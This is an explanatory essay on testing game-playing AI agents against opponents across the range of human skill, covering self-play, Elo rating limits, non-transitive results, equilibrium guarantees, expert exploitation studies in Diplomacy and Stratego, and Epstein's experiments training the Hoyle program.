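# Training and testing game-playing AI across the full range of human skill

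## Background: games, ratings and what it means to do well against a player

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game, such as chess, poker, a video game or a simulated motor race. Research groups usually train an agent against strong opponents, very often copies of itself, and call it a success when it matches or beats human champions. Most people who might later play with or against it are far weaker than those champions. In Dota 2, an online battle game for which the AI company OpenAI built an agent, 58% of players had ratings below 3,000, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). The current and former professionals who tried the agent had ratings from 6,200 to 10,000.

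Suppose a beginner plays an agent that has beaten every professional it has faced. She walks the wrong way, ignores a fight that any professional would take, and buys equipment that nobody buys. The agent has played millions of games, but hardly any of them looked like this. It may well win anyway, but it may also do something foolish. OpenAI's agent did so within days of its victories, when visitors trying to beat it by any means led a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until its tower fell.

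We expect a human champion to be able to handle beginners, having been one and played many since. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, a review of contests between people and programs, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) warn against carrying such expectations over to machines. They note that we expect the best Go player in the world to manage on a board of a different size, but most programs of the time could not do so without further training. Whether a program that beats champions can also handle ordinary players is a similar question. The answer depends on the program's evaluation population, which is the set of players, human or simulated, that researchers test it with, and the weight each player gets in the result.

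### Where an agent's experience comes from

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible move in each situation, and at the start the policy is close to random. The agent plays a game and receives a reward, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that moves that tended to come before a high reward become more probable. This process repeats, perhaps millions of times. Because the reward doesn't identify which move was a mistake, mistakes become apparent only from averages over many games.

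*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Such opponents are easy to obtain, and they improve in step with the learner. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, compared training against the agent's current policy, earlier saved versions of it, and a fixed scripted player. Training against the current policy worked best. The paper attributes this to the opponents being weak early and stronger later, so that the games keep exposing mistakes the agent still makes.

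However, training improves the policy mainly on the situations that come up. Epstein (1993), in *Toward a Theory for Well-Guided Search*, argued that a game learner's experience consists only of the positions it encounters, which are a tiny fraction of the total in any challenging game. Even tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions. She describes an awkward one where the player to move can still draw. Her learning program always chose the wrong move the first time it reached this position, and the right one after it had lost from there. A perfect opponent may never lead the game to such a position, so an agent trained only against perfect opponents may never learn how to play it.

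How narrow an agent's experience is depends on its training opponent. In the 2024 paper *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent trained only against a single baseline program beat that program by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches. But it lost by 0.7 to 14.3 to an agent with the same configuration whose training had included self-play.

Self-play gives an agent a broader range of opponents than that, though all of them are versions of itself. The agent meets weak play early in training, but a half-trained network may make quite different mistakes from a person new to the game. The agent can also forget what it learned early on. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, recall that the developers of an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II found this problem with self-play and had their agent play against all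 its predecessors. Playing against old copies can still leave gaps. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent for a fighting game that did well against tournament professionals but was weak against one "degenerate strategy". The paper's tentative explanation is that the agent had played only old copies of itself, none of which had tried that strategy.

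### Who pays for a mistake

In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If a beginner leaves her queen where the agent can take it, the agent gains as much as she loses. A weak opponent should therefore benefit the agent, provided that it can handle the odd positions she creates.

In a cooperative game, the players share one score. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except her own, and the team must play the cards in order with the help of a few permitted hints. When a beginner plays a wrong card, it hurts the whole team, including the agent. Worse, an agent used to expert partners may read an unintended meaning into the beginner's hint and make a mistake of its own.

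Racing fits neither description. Two drivers fighting over fifth place are competing, since only one of them can have it, but they can also both lose places. If a novice brakes far too early and the agent, a metre behind, runs into him, both cars drop down the field. Because an opponent's mistake can hurt the agent too, the agent has a reason to account for its opponent's skill that a chess program doesn't have.

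### Strategies, and what an opponent can do to them

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to illustrate the game-theory terms for these ideas. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

The best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or, in a cooperative game, with a given partner. If a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every time. This wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 a round. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy maximizes a player's worst-case expected result. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each option at random a third of the time, which averages exactly 0 against any opponent.

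A strategy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against it beyond the value of the game, which is what each side gets when both play an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors that value is 0. The rock-lover has an exploitability of 0.25 a round, and the equilibrium player has none. The player who always chooses paper has an exploitability of 1, because anyone who notices will switch to scissors and win every round. Always choosing paper is therefore the best strategy against the rock-lover but also the most exploitable of the three. The equilibrium player doesn't lose to any opponent on average, but wins nothing on average from the rock-lover. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. In chess or poker, some moves are bad against nearly every strategy, and an equilibrium player profits from them without trying to exploit the opponent.

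Results are non-transitive when they form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as with rock, scissors and paper.

### What a rating predicts

A skill rating is a single number, estimated from game results and used to predict who will win. Dota 2 has its MMR (matchmaking rating) and Microsoft developed one called TrueSkill, but the standard example is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

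E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. After each game A's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual score and E. Analysts often group players into rating bands, ranges such as 1,400 to 1,600 whose players they count together.

When an agent rated 2,500 plays someone rated 2,400, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so E = 1/1.56, or about 64%. Against a player rated 1,500, the exponent is −2.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.003. E is then about 99.7%, so the agent should drop about three points in a thousand games.

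The formula gives that second figure, 99.7%, even if the agent has never played anyone rated 1,500, but the figure is an extrapolation until the agent plays such people. Bertrand and colleagues explain that the Elo model assumes the logarithms of the odds add up along a chain of players, which means the odds themselves multiply. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.78 to 1, so the ten such steps from 2,500 down to 1,500 give odds of about 316 to 1. The agent's odds against a 1,500 player can therefore be calculated if it has played people rated 2,400, who have played people rated 2,300, and so on down.

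Such extrapolations are decent for chess between humans, though the weaker side tends to score slightly better than predicted. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a small sample, counted by the statistician Jeff Sonas, of 199 games in which players rated 2,600 to 2,799 met opponents below 2,000. The favourites scored 96.5%. The formula predicts about 97% at a gap of 600 points, the smallest that these games allow, and 99% at 800. FIDE, the world chess federation, treats gaps of more than 400 points as 400 in its rating calculations, though since October 2025 this no longer applies to players rated 2,650 and above.

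Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. In about 2.1 million human games, players rated far below their opponents did better than the Elo formula predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between chess engines, the reverse was true. Neither database includes games between engines and people, so it is hard to say which pattern should hold there. The human games also don't cover beginners, because every player in them was rated at least 2,000.

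Elo ratings work relatively well in chess. They are much less accurate when results form a cycle, because a single number per player cannot represent one. Suppose that A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. If all three play each other equally often, they end up with the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. If A and C never meet, A settles about 191 points above B, and B about 191 above C, so the formula predicts that A would score 90% against C, when the true figure is 25%. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that the final ratings depend on who plays whom whenever the true odds don't combine in the way Elo requires. An agent rated only on games with strong players could, like A, do much worse against a weaker player than its rating predicts, without anybody noticing.

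Cycles also occur in more complex games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier work that pictures real games as a spinning top, with few cycles among very weak strategies, even fewer among very strong ones, and many in the middle. If cycles among human players follow a similar pattern, a single rating would be least reliable for middling players, who are a large part of the public.

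Elo can rank a player below someone she beats more often than not, even without a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues give a family of three-player examples in which A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a wide margin. If A wins 55% of her games against each opponent, B wins 95% of hers against C, and every pair plays equally often, then B collects more points than A and gets the higher rating. Whether A or B is better depends on which opponents they are likely to face.

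### Four ways to fail with a weaker player

The most obvious failure is losing. Epstein calls how rarely an agent loses its reliability, and she measured this separately from its power, which is how often it wins when its opponent makes mistakes. An agent can have one without the other. A chess program that draws with a beginner has not lost, but it has failed to take advantage of the beginner's mistakes. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player that follows the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average against an opponent who favours rock.

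Cooperative games are different because there is no opponent to beat. An agent may earn a perfect score with a copy of itself but a very low one with a beginner, because it waits for an action that its copy would take and the beginner never does. The shared score at least reflects this failure.

The remaining failure is giving people a game they do not want, which scores do not measure. An agent that beats a beginner in twelve moves every evening has excellent reliability and power, but she may well stop playing. To find that out, somebody has to ask her or watch whether she comes back. Fixing one failure can also make another worse. An agent that exploits one weak player's habits usually becomes more exploitable by others, and the more severely it punishes errors, the less fun it may be to play against.

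People tend to take one of three views on which opponents a game-playing agent should be tested against. Some would use the best players available, because they expect an agent that does well against them to do well against anyone weaker. Others would train and test the agent across the whole range of skill, because weaker players create situations that never arise in strong play. A third group cares less about ratings and would test the agent against players who deliberately search for its weaknesses.

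## The case for testing against the best players

Researchers have mostly measured game-playing AI by testing it against champions. In 1991 and 1992 TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, played more than a hundred games against some of the best players in the world. Its last version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him by 3½ to 2½ a year later. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by 4 to 1. As Canaan and colleagues recount, many people had treated chess as a measure of intelligence in general, so a win over Kasparov drew attention that a win over a club player would not have.

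Poker followed in 2017, when Libratus beat four professionals over a combined 120,000 hands, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where its developers worked. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent beat the world champion team in 2019. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their agent for an online strategy game topped the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

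Critics have called many of these matches unfair. Kasparov complained that IBM had not let him see Deep Blue's earlier games, and pointed out that a computer feels no fear and needs no rest. OpenAI's agent received the health of every visible unit at once, while a person would have to click on each in turn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, beat two professionals while it could observe the whole map. Its developers then made it move its view around as a person does, and it lost a live match to one of the two professionals.

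Canaan and colleagues sort such complaints into seven kinds: what each side can perceive, what actions it can take, how much experience it has, what stored knowledge it can use, how much computing power it has, whether emotions affect it, and what it knows about the world outside the game. They conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

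Most of these complaints are about whether a win shows human-like intelligence. They matter less to whether an agent can handle ordinary players, since an agent that reacts faster than a champion also reacts faster than a beginner. Kasparov's complaint about the missing games is more relevant. A champion who has never seen an agent play has little chance of finding its weaknesses, so the match may measure the agent's strength well without exposing them.

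### If skill runs along a single line

Testing against the best players may make other tests unnecessary. If players can be ranked so that each one beats everyone below her, an agent that beats the champion beats everybody. Games against weaker players would take more time and only confirm this.

Under the Elo formula, two agents with true ratings of 2,500 and 2,700 have expected scores of 99.7% and 99.9% against a player rated 1,500. Telling them apart with any confidence would take several thousand games each. Against a player rated 2,500, their expected scores are 50% and 76%, and a few dozen games each would be enough. If we ignore draws, the information that one game gives about a rating is proportional to E(1 − E), where E is the expected score. This is 0.25 for equal players and about 0.003 for a gap of 1,000 points, so one game against an equal gives about as much information as 80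 games against someone 1,000 points weaker. A research group that can arrange only 20 games with people has a good reason to play them against the best players.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) examines how close skill is to a single line. In the simplest version of the spinning-top picture, a game's strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that style matters less as players improve, which makes the layers narrow near the top, and they found roughly this shape in nine games.

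Their strategies came from programs, but Sanjaya, Wang and Yang found the same shape in records of over a billion human chess games (*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, 2021). Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700, where most of the players also were. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

An agent in the top layer beats all club players, whatever cycles they form among themselves. Those cycles only make it hard to rank club players against each other, so the bulge in the middle, where the public plays, doesn't undermine the case for testing against champions.

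Some match results are consistent with this. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Obscuro scored 80% in 20 games against the top-ranked human, who was rated 2,318, and 97% in 100 games against players rated from 1,450 to 2,006. Given the first result, the Elo formula predicts a score between 96% and 99.8% against the second group, depending on the player, so 97% is at the low end of that range.

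Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, found something similar in Stratego, a board wargame with hidden pieces. Their agent, Ataraxos, scored 85% against the most decorated player in the game's history, counting draws as half a win, and 95% in 40 games against people attending the world championship. Few of the people attending are likely to have been beginners.

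The argument's weak point is its assumption that an agent that beats champions belongs in the top layer. If a clumsy strategy beats the agent, then by definition the agent can't be in a higher layer than that strategy, however many champions it has defeated. A champion match won't reveal this weakness, because champions don't play clumsy strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that training can produce highly exploitable agents that still beat the opponents chosen for them. They cite as an example the exploits people found in OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, and suggest that cycles may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people.

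Transitivity is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games are transitive, but not in the additive way that Elo assumes. Transitivity alone means only that if the agent usually beats the champion, and the champion usually beats the beginner, then the agent usually beats the beginner. The agent could still win 80% of its games against the champion and only 55% against the beginner.

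### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, there is a mathematical reason to expect a good enough agent to hold up against everyone, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let u(x, y) be the agent's average score when it plays strategy x and its opponent plays y. The opponent's average is then −u(x, y). Let x\* and y\* be strategies such that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, and let v = u(x\*, y\*), which is the value of the game. Since the opponent can't gain by switching from y\* to any other strategy y,

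−u(x\*, y) ≤ −u(x\*, y\*), and therefore u(x\*, y) ≥ v.

The agent averages at least v against any strategy y, whether y is a world champion's strategy or a series of random moves. If the opponent departs from y\*, by mistake or otherwise, the agent's average score either rises or stays the same. The proof defines an equilibrium as a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to switch from, while the earlier definition was based on the best worst-case result. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that the two definitions are equivalent in two-player zero-sum games.

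This guarantee applies to average results, not single games, so a few losses to weak players don't prove that an agent is flawed. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even an exact equilibrium player would sometimes lose at Fog of War chess to an opponent who moves at random, because good play leaves some unlikely threats undefended, though Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against such an opponent. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that lost a few games to a weaker program, mostly when that program gambled on early captures with a high-ranking piece. The gamble usually fails but occasionally wins, even against excellent play.

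The equilibrium strategy comes with this guarantee, but it can win less against a weak opponent than a strategy that exploits the opponent's mistakes. Against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each, always choosing paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a game, while equilibrium play earns 0. Over 1,000 games, an equilibrium player misses out on about 400 points. If she instead played the equilibrium strategy half the time and paper the other half, she would earn 0.2 points a game from this opponent, but she would lose 0.5 a game to an opponent who noticed and switched to scissors.

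Designers of poker programs face the same choice. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an algorithm that begins with approximate equilibrium play, records how the opponent departs from it, and then exploits those departures. The algorithm won significantly more against weak programs in two-player limit Texas hold'em than it would have by sticking to approximate equilibrium play, so it has more power in Epstein's terms. The difference would barely show in a match against champions, who make few mistakes to exploit.

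A more serious problem is that agents for large games only approximate an equilibrium. If an agent's exploitability is ε, its guarantee falls from v to v − ε. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain that successful agents for no-limit Texas hold'em use a simplified version of the game, because the full game is too large for current methods. They propose letting an agent exploit weak opponents only in ways that don't lower its own worst-case payoff. That is sensible, but this payoff may already be low, and the opponent who holds the agent to it need not be strong. The best strategy against an agent may be one that would lose to any competent person, as happened with a superhuman Go program.

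The guarantee does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games, because the proof relies on the opponent's score being the negative of the agent's. In other games, a partner or opponent who departs from the equilibrium can hurt both herself and the agent.

Two players can do badly even if each follows an equilibrium strategy. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and score 1 each if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. But if one person follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they collide and score 0, which is less than the average of ½ that each could have guaranteed by tossing a coin. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes that this can happen in coordination games generally.

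Having more than two players causes the same trouble, even in a zero-sum game. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains why. Adding a dummy third player whose score is minus the sum of the other two scores makes any two-player game zero-sum, but the original players still face exactly the same problems.

Agents can still do well in such games. Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Facebook AI noted in its announcement that earlier breakthroughs had all come in games with two players or two teams. But the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its record against professionals, and no theorem guarantees that it would also beat a table of amateurs.

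### Experts as finders of weaknesses

People who suspect that agents have weaknesses can still favour expert testers, on the grounds that experts find weaknesses quickly. Sokota and colleagues designed their Stratego match with this in mind. They spread the 20 games over three weeks and told their opponent, Pim Niemeijer, that the agent would not adapt to him. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won once and drew four times. The schedule partly answers Kasparov's complaint, since it gave Niemeijer time to study the agent between games.

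An older experiment used experts to compare several agents. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player needs 18 centres to win, which is hard to do without cooperating with some rivals. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied a version in which players can communicate only through their moves, in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. A win scored 100%. In a draw, each player's score was the square of her number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average score is a seventh, or 14.3%.

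Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for exploitable weaknesses in three bots. DipNet was an earlier program that imitated human games, and the "blueprint" was an improved program of the same kind. SearchBot started from the blueprint but also computed an approximate equilibrium for each turn before choosing its orders.

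In each game, one human faced six copies of the same bot. This is a severe test, because a trick that works on one copy is likely to work on all six. The experts played 35 games against each bot, five with each of the seven powers. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

The experts had gone from exploiting the bots easily to losing to them on average. With each power, they played DipNet first and SearchBot last, so they had the most practice when they faced the bot they did worst against. That makes the fall in their results more impressive, although they may also have grown tired.

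However, the 5.7% rests on very few successes. Against SearchBot, the experts scored 40% as France and 0% with every other power, which is what two outright wins in 35 games would produce. If every game ended in either an outright win or a score of zero, players whose true average was the break-even 14.3% would win two or fewer about one time in ten. The evidence is strong that SearchBot was harder to exploit than DipNet, but weaker that experts could not do better than break even against it.

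The experts also missed much of the bots' exploitability. Gray and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to exploit the blueprint, and it scored at least 54%, compared with the experts' 22.5%. SearchBot was too slow to train against, so they trained another exploiter against a faster, weaker imitation of it, and that exploiter scored at least 42%. Experts may still be efficient, since 35 games are very few by machine learning standards, but their results give only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is. Gray and colleagues considered performance within a population of human players the most important metric, and also tested exploitability because such a population might adapt to a bot over time.

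Experts share habits, so they may all miss the same things. For certain opening rolls in backgammon, experts favored a risky move called slotting, while TD-Gammon split its back checkers instead. Computer analysis later confirmed that splitting was better, and it is now the standard choice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Libratus beat poker champions with aggressive "overbets" that were not part of top-level play at the time.

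If experts can collectively overlook good moves, they can also overlook bad moves that confuse an agent, and recruiting more experts would do little to uncover them. Beginners have not yet learned which moves to avoid, so they may play some of these by accident.

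## The case for training and testing across the range of skill

Epstein's *Toward an Ideal Trainer* proposed a "game players' Turing test" in 1994. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Epstein's version uses match results instead. A program that holds its own against experts but regularly loses to novices would fail, because human experts don't regularly lose to novices.

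To pass, a program must hardly ever lose (reliability near 100%) and must win about as often as anyone could against the same opponent (near-maximal power). Both measures must also rise as opponents get weaker.

This last condition can catch a weakness that an average score hides. Suppose a program plays 100 games against an expert, winning 8, drawing 90 and losing 2. It then plays 100 against a novice, winning 80, drawing 14 and losing 6. If a draw counts half, its score rises from 53 to 87, but its reliability falls from 98% to 94%. The novice beats it three times as often as the expert does, presumably by reaching positions that it handles badly. The Elo formula assumes that an agent does better against weaker players, whereas Epstein's test requires checking this.

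The test suits games without luck or hidden information, where a perfect player who can force a draw never has to lose. It would need adjusting for poker or Fog of War chess, where even an equilibrium player loses some games to people who move at random. In such games, a program might also reasonably take more risks against a weak opponent, winning more often but also losing more often.

### How perfect opponents narrow a learner's experience

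A perfect opponent punishes every mistake and never sets a bad example, but a learner that trains only against one never sees what happens after an opponent's mistake. When the learner departs from correct play, it loses and learns not to do so again. Soon both sides are playing correctly, and the games follow only the few paths that correct play allows.

Even in tic-tac-toe, these paths cover only a small share of the possible positions. The game has about 750 positions, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. Epstein (2000), in *Learning to Play Expertly*, reports that 1,000 games between her learning program, Hoyle, and a perfect player reached only 72 of them (just under 10%). The perfect player chose at random among equally good moves, so its games were about as varied as perfect play permits. Epstein remarks that much high-level play is formulaic, and that a departure from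 the formula can surprise an expert, human or machine.

The way Hoyle learns makes this worse. When either side loses a game, Hoyle goes back to the loser's last real choice and searches forward from there. If it can work out what the loser should have done, it stores the position with the correct moves. If it runs out of time, it marks the position as dangerous. It does neither after a draw. Tic-tac-toe is a draw when both sides play correctly, so once Hoyle can draw against a perfect trainer, it stores no more of these lessons. By then it has analysed only its own mistakes, so it has had no practice at exploiting an opponent's.

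### Training Hoyle with good and bad opponents

Epstein gave Hoyle a set of procedures called Advisors rather than a neural network. Each Advisor represents a common-sense reason for choosing a move. One looks for an immediate win, and another avoids moves that lose at once. Seven Advisors that Epstein considered always correct go first, in a fixed order. If they don't determine a move, 13 fallible ones vote, with weights that Hoyle learns separately for each game. Hoyle typically learns to play a simple board game well in fewer than 100 games.

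Some of the fallible Advisors rely on memory. One repeats moves Hoyle has seen an expert make, and another repeats Hoyle's own moves from games it didn't lose. Neither helps in a position Hoyle has never encountered.

For *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, Epstein trained Hoyle against a range of opponents at three small games, including tic-tac-toe and lose tic-tac-toe, in which the player who makes three in a row loses. She varied the trainer's "error opportunity", the chance that it picks a random legal move on a given turn instead of a correct one, from 0% (a perfect player) to 100% (a player that always moves at random). A random move may be correct, so the trainer makes mistakes less often than this figure suggests. In another condition, Hoyle trained by playing itself.

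Epstein then tested the trained program against four opponents: a perfect player, a near-perfect "expert", a much weaker "novice" and a random player. She repeated the whole procedure five times for each condition.

At lose tic-tac-toe, Hoyle trained with the perfect player until it had drawn ten games in a row, which met the usual standard of matching the best player available. Yet it lost 12% of its test games against the expert, a slightly worse player than its trainer. But a program that lost 12% of its games to every opponent would still draw ten in a row about 28% of the time, so this result alone doesn't prove that the expert's odd moves caused the losses.

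Training with weaker opponents had limited benefit. At tic-tac-toe, only the trainer with a 10% error opportunity produced a program that passed the test, and no trainer did so at lose tic-tac-toe. With five runs per trainer and so many trainers compared, the 10% trainer's success may be partly luck, and it is weak evidence that 10% is the right amount of noise for other games.

Epstein concluded that random variety is unreliable preparation. For example, suppose an instructive position arises only if the trainer makes two particular mistakes, each when it has five legal moves. A trainer with a 10% error opportunity makes each mistake with a probability of 2%, so it makes both in about one game in 2,500, but Hoyle usually trains for fewer than 100 games. A trainer that always moves at random makes both mistakes in one game in 25, but it keeps moving at random afterwards, so it will often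 fail to punish Hoyle for playing badly.

Noisy trainers also taught Hoyle bad habits. If a trainer fails to punish a poor move and Hoyle wins or draws, the Advisor that repeats Hoyle's past moves will recommend that move again. A perfect trainer doesn't cause this problem, because it punishes every losing move.

Self-play had a different drawback, because a program in charge of its own training may miss important situations. To address this, Epstein combined games against an expert with exploration that the program directs using knowledge it has already acquired. She found this "lesson and practice" training particularly effective.

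Her theory of why it works centers on key nodes, her term for the positions most important to learn from. *Learning in the Right Places* (1993), a related paper on Hoyle, argues that a learner reaches these positions partly through its own reasoning and partly through outside guidance. An expert's games lead the learner to some that it would not have found alone. Practice then lets it try alternatives that the expert would never have allowed.

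Epstein wanted training to cover a broad variety of play at many levels, including expert play, rather than to replace strong trainers with weak ones. *Building a Worthy Opponent*, where she later summarizes this work, lists the importance of a strong opponent alongside the weakness of learning by playing oneself.

### From tic-tac-toe to larger games

Small games make this kind of experiment easier. A computer can work out the correct moves in every position of tic-tac-toe, so Epstein's perfect trainer really was perfect, and she could control how often the others erred. Perfect play is much harder to guarantee in bigger games. Students wrote some of the "perfect" players for Hoyle's larger games, and Epstein says these programs needed correcting whenever Hoyle learned to beat them.

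But the results may not apply to a modern agent. Hoyle learned from a few dozen games and relied heavily on remembered positions. A neural network trained on millions of games can often respond sensibly to positions it hasn't seen because they resemble ones it has. Obscuro and Ataraxos, the agents for Fog of War chess and Stratego, did well against players weaker than the champions they faced, which suggests that not every agent is as brittle as Hoyle.

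Self-play has also turned out much better than Epstein's early work would suggest. Epstein recounts in *Playing for More than the Win* (2022) that DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing only against itself. This shows that self-play can produce great strength. It is weaker evidence about how such programs handle poor opponents, since a program can become far stronger than any person and still have gaps in its play.

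Large games may make the problem worse. Hoyle saw about a tenth of tic-tac-toe in 1,000 games, but no agent will ever see a tenth of the positions in chess. Hoyle's always-correct Advisors also look two moves ahead, one for each side, so it can take an immediate win or block an immediate threat in a position it has never met. An agent that plays the move its network rates highest, without looking ahead, has no such safeguard.

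A program that trains on many games may also forget what it learned early on. Epstein gives the example of Fool's Mate, in which White makes two innocent-looking moves and Black delivers checkmate on the second turn. Chess players learn it as beginners and remember it. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, stores only its latest million games against itself, and Epstein suggests that it could eventually forget Fool's Mate. She doesn't test this, and a network may retain what it learned from a game long after the program discards that game. But Fool's Mate would rarely occur in self-play between strong programs.

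Epstein describes a study comparing Hoyle with people. Eight college students played tic-tac-toe, lose tic-tac-toe and a third small game, achi, against perfect programs. Each student continued until she had drawn seven games in a row or played 25. The students and Hoyle found the games difficult in the same order and favoured the same principles for choosing moves. A cognitive psychologist judged Hoyle a plausible model of how people acquire expertise. However, the students faced only perfect players, so the study doesn't show whether they too would have struggled against an imperfect opponent.

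The test doesn't depend on how an agent learns, so anyone can measure a modern agent's reliability and power against opponents at several levels of skill and see whether they rise as the opponents get weaker. Epstein later wrote that researchers can now gauge the skill of superhuman programs only by pitting them against one another, which is right if the aim is to find out which of two such programs is better. Testing them against weaker players answers the question she asked in 1994, and is just as useful when the programs are superhuman.

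Anyone who runs such a test has to decide how a weak player should play. Random moves are an easy choice, but they may imitate human mistakes poorly. Epstein later built players she called "reasonable", which sometimes replace the perfect move with a sensible one. They choose a sensible move by taking an immediate win if there is one. If there isn't, they avoid a loss within two moves if possible, and if that fails they move at random. The learner therefore faces varied play without obvious blunders.

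### Why a training population may need to cover the middle

The spinning-top theory helped to justify testing against champions, since an agent in the top layer beats everyone below it. It also gives a reason to train against a wide range of players, because an agent may not reach the top without them.

Czarnecki and colleagues start from two features of games that people enjoy. Players improve with practice, so experienced players usually beat newcomers. Each skill level also has several styles of play, and each style does well against some styles and badly against others. There are fewer styles at the highest levels because most styles have a flaw that a strong enough opponent can exploit. There are also fewer at the lowest levels, where players are trying to lose, because few strategies lose to everything else.

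To see why variety matters in training, imagine a strategy game with three middling styles. An early attack beats rapid expansion, rapid expansion beats heavy defence, and heavy defence beats an early attack. An expert strategy beats all three. Suppose the agent begins with early attacks and each new version has to beat only the one before it. The second version may defend heavily, the third may expand rapidly, and the fourth may go back to attacking early. Every version beats its predecessor, but the agent has returned to its first strategy without finding the expert one.

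Now suppose training keeps both the early attack and the heavy defence, and a new version must beat both. None of the three styles can do this, so the next version has to be the expert strategy. More generally, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that an agent keeps improving if the training population is at least as large as the layer the agent has to get through. If the agent starts below the widest layer, the population must be as large as that layer.

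The middle layers of real games can be enormous. To prove this, Czarnecki and colleagues imagine players who each have a number and signal it through their early moves, while each can still win or lose. Both players then consult the same table, which lists the winner of every pairing, and the listed loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a very long cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room to signal 47 different numbers, and Go has room for at least 2^1000.

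Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody plays like this. The proof shows that a vast number of strategies could form cycles, but a training population for a practical agent needs to cover only the styles that the learner or its opponents might adopt. Experiments are needed to find out how many of these styles exist.

### Measuring the top

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the picture on StarCraft II and eight small board games, including Connect Four, Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and both tic-tac-toe games that Epstein used. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so they had to sample. They built programs that searched to different depths, and gave each many random seeds so that programs searching to the same depth would play differently. Some programs tried to lose. This produced about 1,000 agents per board game, and they worked out the result of every pairing.

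They then sorted the agents by a method they call Nash clustering. It uses a game in which each player chooses one of the agents, possibly at random, to play for her. The agents used in an equilibrium strategy for this game form the first cluster. The method removes them, finds an equilibrium among the rest to get the second cluster, and continues until no agents are left. The order of the clusters represents skill, and the size of each cluster represents variety. If the agents are rock, paper, scissors and one that forfeits every round, the first cluster contains rock, paper and scissors, and the second contains only the agent that forfeits.

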